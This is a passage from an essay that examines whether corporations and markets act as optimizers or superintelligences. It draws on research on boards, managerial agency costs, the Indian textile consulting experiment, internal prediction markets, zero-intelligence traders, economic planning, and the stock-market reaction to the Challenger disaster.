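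The choice of procedure also changes which mistakes the board makes. Suppose each director judges each condition correctly 60 percent of the time, independently. When the store is worth opening, a board that votes on the conditions opens it about 42 percent of the time, and a board that votes directly on the decision opens it about 30 percent of the time. When one condition fails, voting on the conditions wrongly opens the store about 23 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for voting directly. A firm can therefore become more or less cautious by changing how it counts votes, even if its directors' judgments stay the same.

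List and Pettit think a group organized in this way can be a real agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that List counts suitably organized firms, courts and states as agents because social scientists can't make sense of their behavior otherwise. Peter French had earlier argued that a corporation's "internal decision structure", meaning its organization chart and decision-making rules, turns the intentions of many people into a decision that belongs to the corporation.

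Manuel Velasquez objects that actions always originate in people. According to Fourie, Velasquez distinguishes intrinsic intentions, which exist in a conscious mind, from "as-if" intentions, which we attribute to a group by analogy or for legal convenience. His objection matters a lot for blame, but less for whether a firm is an optimizer, since an optimizer needs no beliefs or wishes. A group is an optimizer if its decisions consistently push toward one outcome, and the example of the three directors shows that this requires a procedure and someone who follows it.

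A firm can be perfectly consistent without being devoted to profit, since its board could use List and Pettit's procedures to pursue market share, family honor or a quiet life instead.

### Managers who spend other people's money

The people who run a large company usually own very little of it. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling worked out what follows. Suppose a manager owns a share $\alpha$ of the firm and can buy himself a benefit that costs the firm $C$ and is worth $v$ to him. If nobody stops him, he gains by buying it whenever

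$$v > \alpha C$$

A sole owner has $\alpha = 1$, so he buys only what is worth its full price to him. A manager with 1 percent of the shares who refits the executive floor for $2 million bears $20,000 of the cost, so he gains even if the refit is worth only $100,000 to him.

Owners can limit this by monitoring managers or paying them in shares, but both have drawbacks. Auditors and outside directors cost money, and directors may be friends of the people they watch. A manager with most of his wealth in the firm's shares may turn down risky projects that diversified shareholders would like him to take. A shareholder who owns a thousandth of the firm gets a thousandth of the benefit of supervising it properly, so she has little reason to try.

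Managers' perks probably cost firms less than their avoidance of difficult decisions. When American states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder, managers in the protected firms had less reason to fear losing their jobs. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, compared these firms with others that the laws didn't cover. The protected firms paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Empire-building managers would have opened more plants, so these managers seem to have used their freedom mainly to avoid difficult decisions, a pattern that also appears as inertia in retail pricing.

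The tobacco case did not test whether a firm's conduct survives a change of leadership, but studies of managers who move between firms come close to testing this. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed top managers from one company to another. Some managers kept their preferences, such as for acquisitions or debt, and knowing who was in charge helped to predict what a firm did. This seems to count against the idea that the firm itself is the optimizer and its people are replaceable.

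But boards may hire a particular manager because they have already decided to change course. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at chief executives who left for outside reasons such as death or illness. Firms changed their policies no more than usual after these departures, but made unusually large changes after departures that the board had probably brought about. So boards may well choose managers to suit a policy, which would give firms more continuity than Bertrand and Schoar's results suggest. Even then, the continuity comes from the board, another small group of people with interests of their own.

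The evidence on retail pricing, split boards and comfortable managers fits Stross's comparison of revenue to breathing better than it fits the idea that firms maximize profit. Most firms respond to profit when it is large and easy to see, but they leave a good deal of it uncollected.

### Free advice for textile mills

A firm that falls short of its goal could still be dangerous if it steadily got better at pursuing that goal. It is hard to tell from successful companies whether firms do this, because a well-managed firm may owe its success to good products or luck. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by running a randomized experiment on cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai.

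The experiment covered 17 firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. Consultants from an international firm spent a month diagnosing problems at all 20 plants, 14 in the treatment group and 6 in the control group. The treatment plants then got four more months of help putting the recommendations into practice. The control plants got only the diagnosis, which gave the researchers the data for a comparison.

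The consultants recommended 38 practices, most of them routine in American or Japanese factories. Workers were to record every defect by type so that managers could trace it to a loom or a batch of yarn. Managers were to hold daily meetings about quality, maintain machines before they broke down, keep track of the yarn in storage and reward staff who did well. In many plants before the experiment, tools and scrap lay around the looms, and uncounted yarn rotted in storage.

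Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the firms that got help had opened more plants. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of business policies, reports that defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, while output rose by 9.4 percent. The improvements added about $325,000 a year to each plant's profit. At the consultants' normal price of about $250,000, a firm would have recovered its money in roughly nine months. Plants that received only the diagnosis mostly skipped the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined responsibilities.

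The estimate is fairly uncertain. With 20 plants, one or two unusual owners can move the average, and an early draft under the same title (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) put the gain at 11 percent. But even 11 percent is a large gain for the mills to have missed, and it means they were not instrumentally efficient relative to a consultant who had spent a month there.

The owners often hadn't made these changes themselves because they didn't know that many of the practices existed or didn't see how the practices could help them, according to *Does Management Matter?*, a digest from NBER, the American research organization that published the early draft. Owners had heard of recording defects, but thought their quality was good enough because it was no worse than their neighbors'. Firms can't easily notice that they lack a way to detect problems, since a plant that doesn't record its defects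 has no figures to show what they cost.

Bloom and colleagues found that competition hadn't driven badly managed mills out of business, apparently because limits on managers' time kept the better mills from expanding. Owners feared theft, so they trusted only close relatives, nearly always men, with senior jobs. The number of male relatives in the owning family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

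Nicholas Bloom and three of the original team returned in 2017 and reported their findings in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The plants that had received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, most often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. They were still ahead of the control plants in both management and performance. The practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms, but few had demonstrably spread between firms.

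This is modest self-modification. The mills did redesign how they noticed and solved problems, and they benefited. But outsiders prompted the changes, half of the changes wore off within a decade, and the plants didn't use their new abilities to find further improvements faster and faster. Some firms are much better at this. Toyota has spent decades asking its assembly workers to improve their own jobs, and other carmakers have sent people to study how it does so. Even Toyota's progress was gradual, though, because a better factory procedure speeds up production without speeding up anyone's thinking. Arbital argues more generally that a corporation's thinking happens almost entirely in human heads, and that the corporation can't rewrite the basic methods those heads use. When it tries a crude version of this by adding rules and procedures, it often becomes too bureaucratic.

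### Betting inside Google, Ford and Koch

Internal prediction markets let a firm improve how it combines people's judgments, even though it can't improve the people. Employees trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as one dollar, if an event happens. A price of 70 cents can then serve as a forecast that the event is about 70 percent likely.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest. Google opened its markets to all employees and asked mostly whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford let selected employees forecast weekly sales of six vehicle models and guess which new features customers would like. The third firm, Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and paper, invited 58 people to bet on commodity prices, economic statistics and politics, and 57 of them did. (The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz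 (2015), doesn't name Koch and calls it Firm X.)

The markets beat the available experts at all three firms. Ford offers the best comparison, because it has professional forecasters whose figures it uses to order parts. The market's mean squared error, the average of the squared forecasting errors, was 25 percent lower than theirs, which means its typical error was about 13 percent smaller. But the comparison covers only 13 weeks, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two were equally good ($p = 0.104$). At Google and Koch, the "expert forecast" was the set of ranges an expert drew up when designing the contracts, and he may not have put much effort into it.

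The markets' errors resembled the firms' own. At Google, prices were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Employees could influence those outcomes and might have wanted to look good. People working on a project and their friends were more likely to bet on its success, and new hires were optimistic too. When Google's share price rose by 2 percent in a day, employees priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, but the effect disappeared within a couple of days. Ford's market on car features was worse. It badly overrated features that divided employees, and these almost never appealed to the customers in Ford's focus groups.

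Most of these biases shrank over time. Experienced traders profited by betting against them, while unsuccessful traders tended to drop out. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not check whether the feature market would also have improved, because Ford changed its rules after about two weeks. Cowgill was not a neutral observer, since he had helped create Google's markets and had worked at Google for years, but the article reports the failures in detail.

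At least once, a forecast changed what managers did. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to fill a particular senior executive job, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. A senior manager joked about the bets to the whole company. Then he and his colleagues changed their plans for the job, and Google filled it that quarter.

The companies in the study had discontinued their prediction markets, according to a remark by the economist Robin Hanson, who designed some of the earliest such markets, reported on the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015). A firm that cared mainly about thinking better would presumably have kept them. Google's reasons were partly accidental. Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), writes that the founders of its first market, Prophit, planned to release it to the public and treated the internal version as a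 trial. They couldn't get American regulators to approve it, the engineers moved on, and the last bets paid out in 2011.

Schwarz launched a second market at Google in April 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet on it by late 2022. He still found it hard to interest managers. He had earlier built a small market on safety measures at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. An executive there told him that the market would help divisions share information, then said that the executive's own division aimed to restrict that information. Back at Google, the managers who forecast demand for data centers mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate. But their superiors judged them on whether their forecasts were transparent and easy to adjust, and the company also used the forecasts to decide which parts of the business got scarce machines. Greater accuracy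 would have saved Google money but done little for the managers whose approval the market needed.

Arbital suggests that firms avoid these markets because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Schwarz's account partly fits this, but he also blames his own work. In 2022 he ran a contest on large language models, in which employees forecast Google's progress. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he realized that Google's executives would have cared much more about forecasts of what OpenAI and Microsoft would do next. Employees who worked closely with Google's models were much less surprised than the executives. Google had a market that could have collected what these employees knew, but nobody had used it to ask about OpenAI and Microsoft.

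He draws on Samotsvety's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), a report by a group of forecasters, for the rule that an internal market must produce information worth more than the market costs. This is a fair defense of firms that don't have one, because writing clear questions takes skilled people's time and a correct forecast is useless if no decision depends on it.

Internal prediction markets still look rare, though nobody keeps a reliable count of the firms that have them. In 2024 an Anthropic employee announced that the company had started one aimed at decision-makers. Since then, attention has shifted to public markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where anyone can bet on company news. In a teaching case from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, students consider how much weight a firm should give such prices next to its own forecasts. Many firms haven't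 even decided how to treat these markets as a legal risk. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reports that few of the more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other organizations it asked had explicit rules on employees' bets.

### Do companies evolve?

Corporations might improve even if no single one is good at improving itself. Bad firms go bankrupt and good ones survive, so over many generations competition could produce firms that are very well adapted to making money, much as natural selection produced eyes without foresight.

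Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that competition and death aren't enough for this. He starts from an equation by the population geneticist George Price. In its simplest form it gives the change in the average value of a trait $z$ from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $w$ is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the average. The covariance is large when the trait varies a lot and individuals with more of it have clearly more offspring. This simple form assumes that offspring inherit the trait faithfully. DNA is copied almost perfectly, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene that gives a 3 percent advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and stay there while other useful genes build on it.

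Companies have nothing like this. A corporation occasionally spins off another, but much of its character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied. If a company barely resembles its ancestor from four generations earlier, any selection before that has left no trace.

A simple model shows how much faithful copying matters. Suppose selection improves some trait by $s$ in each generation, and each new firm keeps only a share $h$ of the accumulated improvement, falling back for the rest to what its founders would have done anyway. However many generations pass, the improvement that new firms inherit can never exceed

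$$\frac{h\,s}{1 - h}$$

The limit is $s$, the gain from a single round of selection, when $h = 0.5$, and $99s$ when $h = 0.99$.

Yudkowsky concludes that people design the complicated features of corporations, and that bankruptcy then crudely filters the results. If half of all firms fail, a firm's survival provides about as much information as one coin toss, while describing a working accounting department would take thousands of yes-or-no answers. He compares firms to stars. Short-lived stars are harder to find in the sky, but this doesn't make later stars burn longer.

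The evidence on company lifespans fits his argument fairly well. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. In every industry, about half the companies trading at any given time disappeared within roughly a decade. A company's chance of disappearing in the next year hardly depended on its age. With a half-life of ten years, that chance is about 7 percent a year, and only one company in 32 lasts 50 years. If firms steadily became better at surviving, old ones should have been safer than young ones.

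These figures are hard to interpret because many of the companies disappeared when another firm bought them. A merger can end a badly run company, or it can reward a good one and carry its methods into a larger firm. The data also start when a company's shares begin trading, so they leave out the many small businesses that fail in their first years.

Evolutionary economists reply that Yudkowsky should look for inheritance in a firm's routines. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), treat these routines as roughly the counterpart of genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as ordering stock, training a cashier or deciding which products to drop. It can outlast the employees who carry it out and spread without the firm having offspring. A firm with better routines earns more and grows, so its routines are used in a larger share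 of the industry. Price's equation still applies if $w$ measures growth.

A better routine spreads slowly if it spreads only because the firms using it grow faster. If those firms grow by 5 percent a year and the others by 1 percent, the routine takes about 113 years to go from a tenth of the industry to nine-tenths. Imitation can be much faster. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that when a corporation develops a successful idea, others are likely to copy it. Another replied that American manufacturers had been very slow to adopt statistical quality control, which had been available since the 1930s.

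The Indian mills support the second reader, since useful practices hardly spread between firms. But they did spread between plants within a firm, which is where Nelson and Winter's reply is strongest. A retail chain opens hundreds of stores with the same layout, software and manuals, which is about as close as any business comes to copying itself faithfully. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that nearly all of the growth in labor productivity in American retailing during the 1990s came from more productive stores replacing less productive ones, and many of the new stores belonged to national chains. Selection worked on this scale because successful stores could be copied.

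Yudkowsky is right that copying a store is very different from biological evolution, since people designed the store and chose to copy it. But copying lets an industry improve even when most existing shops never change. It also spreads mistakes. A chain that can reproduce a good stockroom in 500 towns also reproduces its prices there, regardless of what people can afford.

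## How a market allocates goods, from tin prices to random traders

Retail chains pay people to set prices, and those people still miss some profit, but nobody has that job in a commodity market. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), uses tin to explain how such a market works. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Firms that use it buy less or switch to substitutes, which raises the price of the substitutes, and so on through the economy. Perhaps only a handful of people know why tin became scarce, but the higher price leads the rest to use less of it.

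Hayek was careful about which problem this solves. If one mind knew everybody's wants, every stock of material and every method of production, finding the best use of tin would be a matter of calculation. Suppose another ton is worth $30,000 to a solder maker and $20,000 to a can maker. Moving a ton from cans to solder then raises the total by $10,000, so under the best allocation the last ton is worth the same to both. A single market price $p$ brings this about without anyone comparing the two firms, because each firm buys tin until one more ton is worth only what it costs:

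$$\text{value of last ton in cans} = \text{value of last ton in solder} = p$$

But no one person has all the information needed to allocate goods. A shipper knows about a half-empty vessel and a foreman knows about an idle machine, and much of this knowledge is out of date before any office could collect it. Hayek asked how a society can use knowledge that nobody has in full, when only the individuals concerned can judge how important their purposes are.

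A price transmits how scarce tin is compared with the other things a firm could buy. It leaves out the cause of the scarcity, where it arose, and how long it will last. Hayek counts this as an advantage, since people have to watch only a few numbers. He is right about a firm that is deciding how much solder to buy this week. A firm that is deciding whether to redesign its products around aluminum needs to know more, because a month-long strike and an exhausted mine could raise today's price by the same amount. (Prices for tin delivered in later years supply part of what is missing.)

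Hayek claims that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to, though he doesn't claim that their adjustments are perfect. In his view, the price system brings about a solution that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached, and so extends the use of resources "beyond the span of the control of any one mind". That is close to a claim of superhuman intelligence, and it can be measured in a small example.

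### Four buyers and four sellers

Each buyer below wants one unit of some good and each seller has one to sell. A buyer's value is the most she would pay, and a seller's cost is the least he would accept.

| Buyer | Value | Seller | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | W | 20 |
| B | 80 | X | 40 |
| C | 60 | Y | 50 |
| D | 40 | Z | 90 |

If a buyer who values a good at $v$ pays price $p$ to a seller whose cost is $c$, she gains $v - p$ and he gains $p - c$. Together they gain $v - c$, and the price only determines how they split it. The total gain across all trades is therefore the sum of the buyers' values minus the sum of the sellers' costs. It depends on who trades but not on who trades with whom.

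The best outcome is for A, B and C to buy and for W, X and Y to sell, which yields $240 - 110 = 130$. Bringing in D and Z would add 40 and subtract 90. Any price between 50 and 60 produces this outcome, because exactly these six people want to trade at such a price, and none of them needs to see the table to decide.

Economists score a market by its allocative efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{gains the traders achieve}}{\text{largest possible gains}}$$

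Suppose D arrives early and buys from W at a price of 30, which leaves both better off. A then buys from X, and B buys from Y. C would pay 60, but the only seller left is Z, who wants 90. The total gain is $20 + 60 + 30 = 110$, so efficiency is 85 percent. D has displaced C, so the loss is C's value minus D's.

A market can be much less efficient than this even when no one loses money. If A buys from Z, B from Y, C from X and D from W, all eight people come out ahead, but their total gain is only 80, or 62 percent of the maximum. Tubaro's *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) gives a similar example with five units on each side, in which a bad set of trades achieves only 33 percent without anyone losing money.

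### Programs that trade at random

After the stock market crash of 1987, which press reports blamed on computerized trading, the economist Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes a double auction there in which six buyers and six sellers, mostly business students, traded from keyboards. Buyers posted bids and sellers posted asks whenever they liked, and a trade took place when a bid and an ask met. Each student knew only his or her own values or costs. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

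The students then wrote programs to trade for them. Prices reached the predicted range again, though they stayed more volatile. When the students challenged Sunder to write his own program, he and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to them. The program avoided trades that would lose money, but it had no memory, didn't learn and didn't optimize for profit.

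A market of twelve copies of a random trading program achieved around 99 percent of the possible gains, almost the same as the human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but the several they found didn't change the result.

The experiment they published in 1993 covered five markets of twelve traders each, according to Choo's lecture slides *Asset Market Experiments*. It also included programs that could make losing trades. Prices in their markets swung without approaching the equilibrium, and Tubaro reports that efficiency was low. In the four-buyer market, efficiency would likewise be low because programs that can trade at a loss keep trading until D and Z have traded too, which leaves them with 80 out of a possible 130 however they pair off.

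The random programs that avoid losses do well mainly because the auction gives priority to the highest bid. If buyer A values the good at 100, buyer D values it at 40, and each bids at random up to that value, D outbids A only 20 percent of the time. A buyer whose value is closer to A's would outbid her more often, but less value would be lost when that buyer took her place.

This trade-off puts a floor under efficiency. Suppose one buyer values a unit at 1, its seller has no costs, and a huge number of rival buyers value it at $a$. The highest rival bid is then almost exactly $a$, so the first buyer loses the unit with probability $a$. Each time, the market forgoes a gain of $1 - a$. The expected loss is

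$$a(1 - a) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so efficiency averages at least 75 percent. Sunder gives the same figure for auctions in which offers are binding and the best offer has priority. Letting sellers compete as well raises the floor to 81 percent. These are worst cases, and the classroom markets did far better.

### When random traders get the price wrong

The random programs are much less reliable at finding the right price. In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten, then at Hewlett-Packard, proved that the average price can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that one can calculate the error in advance.

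Suppose five sellers each have a cost of 50 and four buyers each have a value of 100. One seller will be left with an unsold unit, so competition among sellers should push the price down to 50. Now suppose the traders act randomly, with sellers asking for anything from 50 to 200 and buyers bidding anything from 0 to 100. A trade requires both numbers to fall between 50 and 100, with the bid above the ask. If traders draw numbers one buyer-seller pair at a time, and half of the trades take place at the bid and half at the ask, the average price is 75, which is 50 percent above the competitive price. All four buyers still get a unit, so the allocation is 100 percent efficient.

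Cliff and Bruten then built programs that also made random offers but used simple machine learning to adjust them. These programs' prices came significantly closer to those of human traders.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, argue that prices did not really converge even in Gode and Sunder's own markets. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs, 1.70 with people, and 1.74 with a program that used past offers to estimate how likely its next offer was to succeed. The random programs' prices narrow within a period because the buyers who can pay the most and the sellers who can accept the least tend to trade first and leave. But the prices spread out again when the next period begins.

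Gjerstad and Shachat imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the day pays $624 for a contract, the next $371 and the next $736, until the last buyer pays close to the equilibrium price. A baker who watched those prices would learn very little about the supply of wheat. Hayek's tin users use the price to judge how much to economize, so his mechanism needs traders who at least notice what other people have paid. The random programs reproduce the efficient allocation in a small market, but they don't produce the price signal that Hayek thought made a large market work.

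### Whose intelligence is it?

The random programs' high efficiency is puzzling because none of the traders is intelligent. Sunder answers that some intelligence "appears to be embedded in the rules and structure of markets". He suggests that double auctions may have evolved because they were useful to traders, who didn't need to understand why they worked.

Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, found some support for this outside the classroom. They used data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which traders place orders at random. The model explained most of the variation across stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. How orders arrive and accumulate seems to matter more for the size of this gap than what the traders are thinking.

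However, the ban on losses isn't really one of the market's rules. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that an exchange can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because only she knows its worth. To enforce such a rule, the organizers would have to question buyers and take away their spare cash. Real traders avoid losses because they know what they want and care about getting it. Tubaro likewise concludes that the programs' intelligence lies somewhere between zero and full optimization.

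I think the critics are right about this, and their point applies to more than the ban. Gode and Sunder gave each program its value or cost. In a real tin market, people have to work these numbers out, because the auction rules can make good use of them but can't supply them. For example, a can maker's engineers have to find out whether a thinner coating would keep food safe before anyone at the firm can say what another ton of tin is worth.

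An experiment by Brian Kluger and Steve Wyatt (2004), which Choo also describes, showed that a market can price something correctly when only a few traders understand its value, but not when everyone is confused. It used the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people think the chance is one in two. With a prize of $100, the right to switch is worth about $67, but a mistaken trader would value it at $50. Groups of six people traded this right. Prices were roughly correct if at least two of the six understood the problem, because they competed to buy from anyone who sold too cheaply. The economists Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran noted that this happened in only a quarter of the groups.

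### What the efficiency score ignores

A score of 100 percent means the goods went to the people willing to pay the most for them. Suppose the units in the four-buyer market are doses of a medicine, and D is the sickest buyer but has only 40 to spend. In the efficient outcome, D gets no dose. If a relative gives D another 60, she can offer 100, and the efficient outcome now leaves out C instead, even though nobody's illness has changed.

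In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), an essay about economic planning, the statistician Cosma Shalizi stresses that markets respond to what careful economists call "effective" demand, meaning demand with money behind it. At the extreme, people starve because others can pay more for the food. Shalizi blames the combination of exchange and gross inequality, rather than exchange itself, and argues that a market reflects needs much better when people have roughly comparable amounts to spend.

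The score also leaves out harm to anyone who isn't trading. Suppose when seller Y makes a unit, the smoke does 30 worth of damage to his neighbors. Y's sale to C gains the two of them 10 but leaves traders and neighbors together 20 worse off. The gain of 10 still counts toward the maximum of 130. A tax of 30 would raise Y's cost to 80, and he would stay out of the market. The market would then handle the harm correctly, but only after somebody outside it had noticed the smoke, measured the damage and imposed the tax.

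### Could a planner do the same calculation?

If a market only carries out a calculation, a large enough computer might replace it. Shalizi's essay estimates how large. A planner could use linear programming, a method for choosing $n$ quantities that maximize a weighted total while respecting $m$ limits on labor, materials and so on. The best guarantee Shalizi knew of for the number of steps was proportional to

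$$(m + n)^{3/2}\, n^{2} \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error the planner will accept. If the number of limits grows along with the number of products, the work grows as $n^{3.5}$.

In 1983 the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, according to the economist Alec Nove. By 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk doesn't help somebody in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables. That multiplies the work by $1000^{3.5}$, or about 30 billion, so the one-second calculation would take roughly a thousand years. Planners could instead calculate only the right prices and let people trade at them, but nobody knew a quicker way to do that either.

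In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose guaranteed running time grows roughly as $n^{2.37}$. On Shalizi's other assumptions, this would cut the calculation from a thousand years to about five months. The result is theoretical, and everyday software doesn't rely on it, but it shows how much the estimate depends on which algorithms people have found.

I put more weight on two of Shalizi's other obstacles, which faster computers don't remove. The planners need a weight for every product in every place, so they can decide how many towels are worth giving up for one more diaper. No person has preferences that detailed, and a committee would have to invent most of them. The planners also need to know what each factory can produce, which is Hayek's problem again, with the added difficulty that factory managers have reasons to lie.

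Markets have computational limits too. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own. In 2006, the computer scientists Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast method. Other researchers have proved similar results for the equilibrium prices of some model economies. If no computer could find those prices in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how traders could. These results describe worst cases, and equilibrium prices may be easier to find in real economies, but an economist can't assume that a market reaches an equilibrium just because one exists.

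The economist Robert Axtell studied a more modest process, in which people trade in pairs. Shalizi reports that this trading comes within $\epsilon$ of an equilibrium in a time proportional to $n^{2} \log(1/\epsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of goods. With a thousand times as many goods, the work grows a million times instead of 30 billion times, and many pairs can trade at once. However, the result depends on who happened to meet whom first. Axtell's traders do less work than Shalizi's planner partly because they are solving an easier problem.

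Both systems also work less well when a large operation is cheaper per unit than a small one. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much to run half empty as full. When there are many such fixed costs, planners have no general method that works quickly, and the optimality theorems for markets no longer apply because large firms can become monopolies.

### Can something without goals or beliefs be a superintelligence?

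A market isn't a group agent, because it has nothing like the procedure that lets a board of directors reach a consistent set of judgments. It has no view about tin and no plan for next year. Its prices can serve as forecasts, but a price is a number at which two people agreed to trade, possibly because they expected different things.

It is also doubtful that a market has a goal. Shalizi observes that a firm can aim at profit because profit is a claim on things that other people make, but it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximize claims on itself. Even if we describe a market as steering toward the largest total gain in money, that target changed as soon as D's relative gave her 60, and nothing in the market resisted. A paperclip maximizer would resist any attempt to change its goal to making staples. Traders may lobby against a tax that hurts them, but they do so as people and firms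 with their own interests.

The best argument for calling a market a superintelligence is that only its performance matters. I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it can do, and a chess program can beat a person without wanting to win. The price system allocates millions of goods among millions of people better than any person or planning office has so far.

I accept the part of this argument about goals and beliefs. If a blind process could prove theorems, design reactors and win wars better than all of humanity, it would count as a superintelligence even if nobody could find a belief in it. It might be good or bad for people. A commenter in the discussion thread *Central planning is intractable* makes this point about markets, arguing that a powerful optimizer is friendly only if it moves resources toward what people would want on reflection. The medicine example suggests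 that a market will do this for some people and not for others, depending on how much money they have.

Markets don't qualify as superintelligences because they are narrow. Allocation is one domain, and the random programs suggest that a simple version of it is easy once everybody knows their own values and costs. Random bidding scores 99 percent on this test, so a high score is little evidence of intelligence. Most of the difficult thinking happens outside markets, much of it inside firms. Shalizi quotes a thought experiment by Herbert Simon, in which a visitor from Mars looks at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. Simon expected the visitor to report large green areas connected by red lines, because most people spend their working day inside an organization that directs their work.

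Markets are therefore superhuman at one important task, allocating goods, but they depend on people for nearly everything that makes the task worth doing. If programs that trade at random replaced every trader in the tin market, and somebody kept telling them what tin was worth to each firm, most of the tin would probably still go to the firms that valued it most, but nobody would be looking for new mines.

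## What stock prices know, from the Challenger explosion to the Palm share sale

The random trading programs did well because each had been given a value for the goods. Nobody can give the buyer of a share such a value, because a share is a claim on a company's future profits. Its price is therefore partly a forecast, which traders have to make themselves. They seem to have done this remarkably well on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart. Their forecasts seem to have been remarkably bad on 2 March 2000, when the technology company 3Com sold shares in its subsidiary Palm.

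### Four contractors on the day of the crash

Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. Eastern time, and the Dow Jones news wire reported it eight minutes later. The shuttle's four main contractors were all listed companies. Rockwell International made the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) reconstructed that day's trading in all four stocks.

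Investors at first sold shares in all four companies. Within half an hour Lockheed had fallen by as much as 5 percent, Rockwell by 6 and Martin Marietta by 8.5. So many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in it at 11:52. It next traded at 12:36, on another exchange.

| Change in price | By 12:36 p.m. | By 1:00 p.m. | Whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | −6.0% | −7.7% | −11.9% |
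| Martin Marietta | −8.1% | −6.7% | −3.3% |
| Rockwell | −1.8% | −4.3% | −2.5% |
| Lockheed | −4.8% | −4.8% | −2.1% |

(The first two columns measure from the price at 11:30 that morning, and the last from the previous day's close.)

Thiokol's loss for the day was more than six times the standard deviation of its daily returns over the previous three months. The other three losses were within two standard deviations.

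The official explanation took more than four months. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, and on 11 February one of its members, Richard Feynman, showed that the rubber rings sealing the joints of Thiokol's boosters lost their resilience in the cold. The commission's report, published on 9 June, blamed those seals. Traders were well ahead of that report, but only days ahead of informed suspicion. Newspapers were discussing the boosters by the end of January, and on 3 February the New York Times reported that Thiokol was facing the closest scrutiny.

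Maloney and Mulherin conclude that the stock market identified the guilty firm within minutes. Their evidence for that speed is the trading halt, which shows that investors had stopped buying Thiokol while they were still willing to buy the others. The prices alone don't quite show it, because Thiokol's fall took most of the afternoon to stand out. At 12:36, almost an hour after the explosion, Martin Marietta had fallen further than Thiokol, and at one o'clock the two were only a point apart.

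Thiokol lost about $200 million of market value, close to what the accident later cost it by Maloney and Mulherin's estimates. These add up to $207 million: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, $40 million in profit forgone on repairs, and $150 million in profit forgone on a contract for which it stopped bidding. The closeness of the two figures depends heavily on the last item, which is almost three-quarters of the total and assumes a 10 percent profit on a contract that Thiokol might not have won anyway.

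### The missing informed traders

Some people did know about the seals. NASA had worried about them since at least 1982, Thiokol had asked a meeting of engineers for help three months before the launch, and on the morning of the launch Thiokol engineers recommended a postponement because of the cold. The obvious explanation for Thiokol's share price is that one of these people, or somebody they talked to, sold shares.

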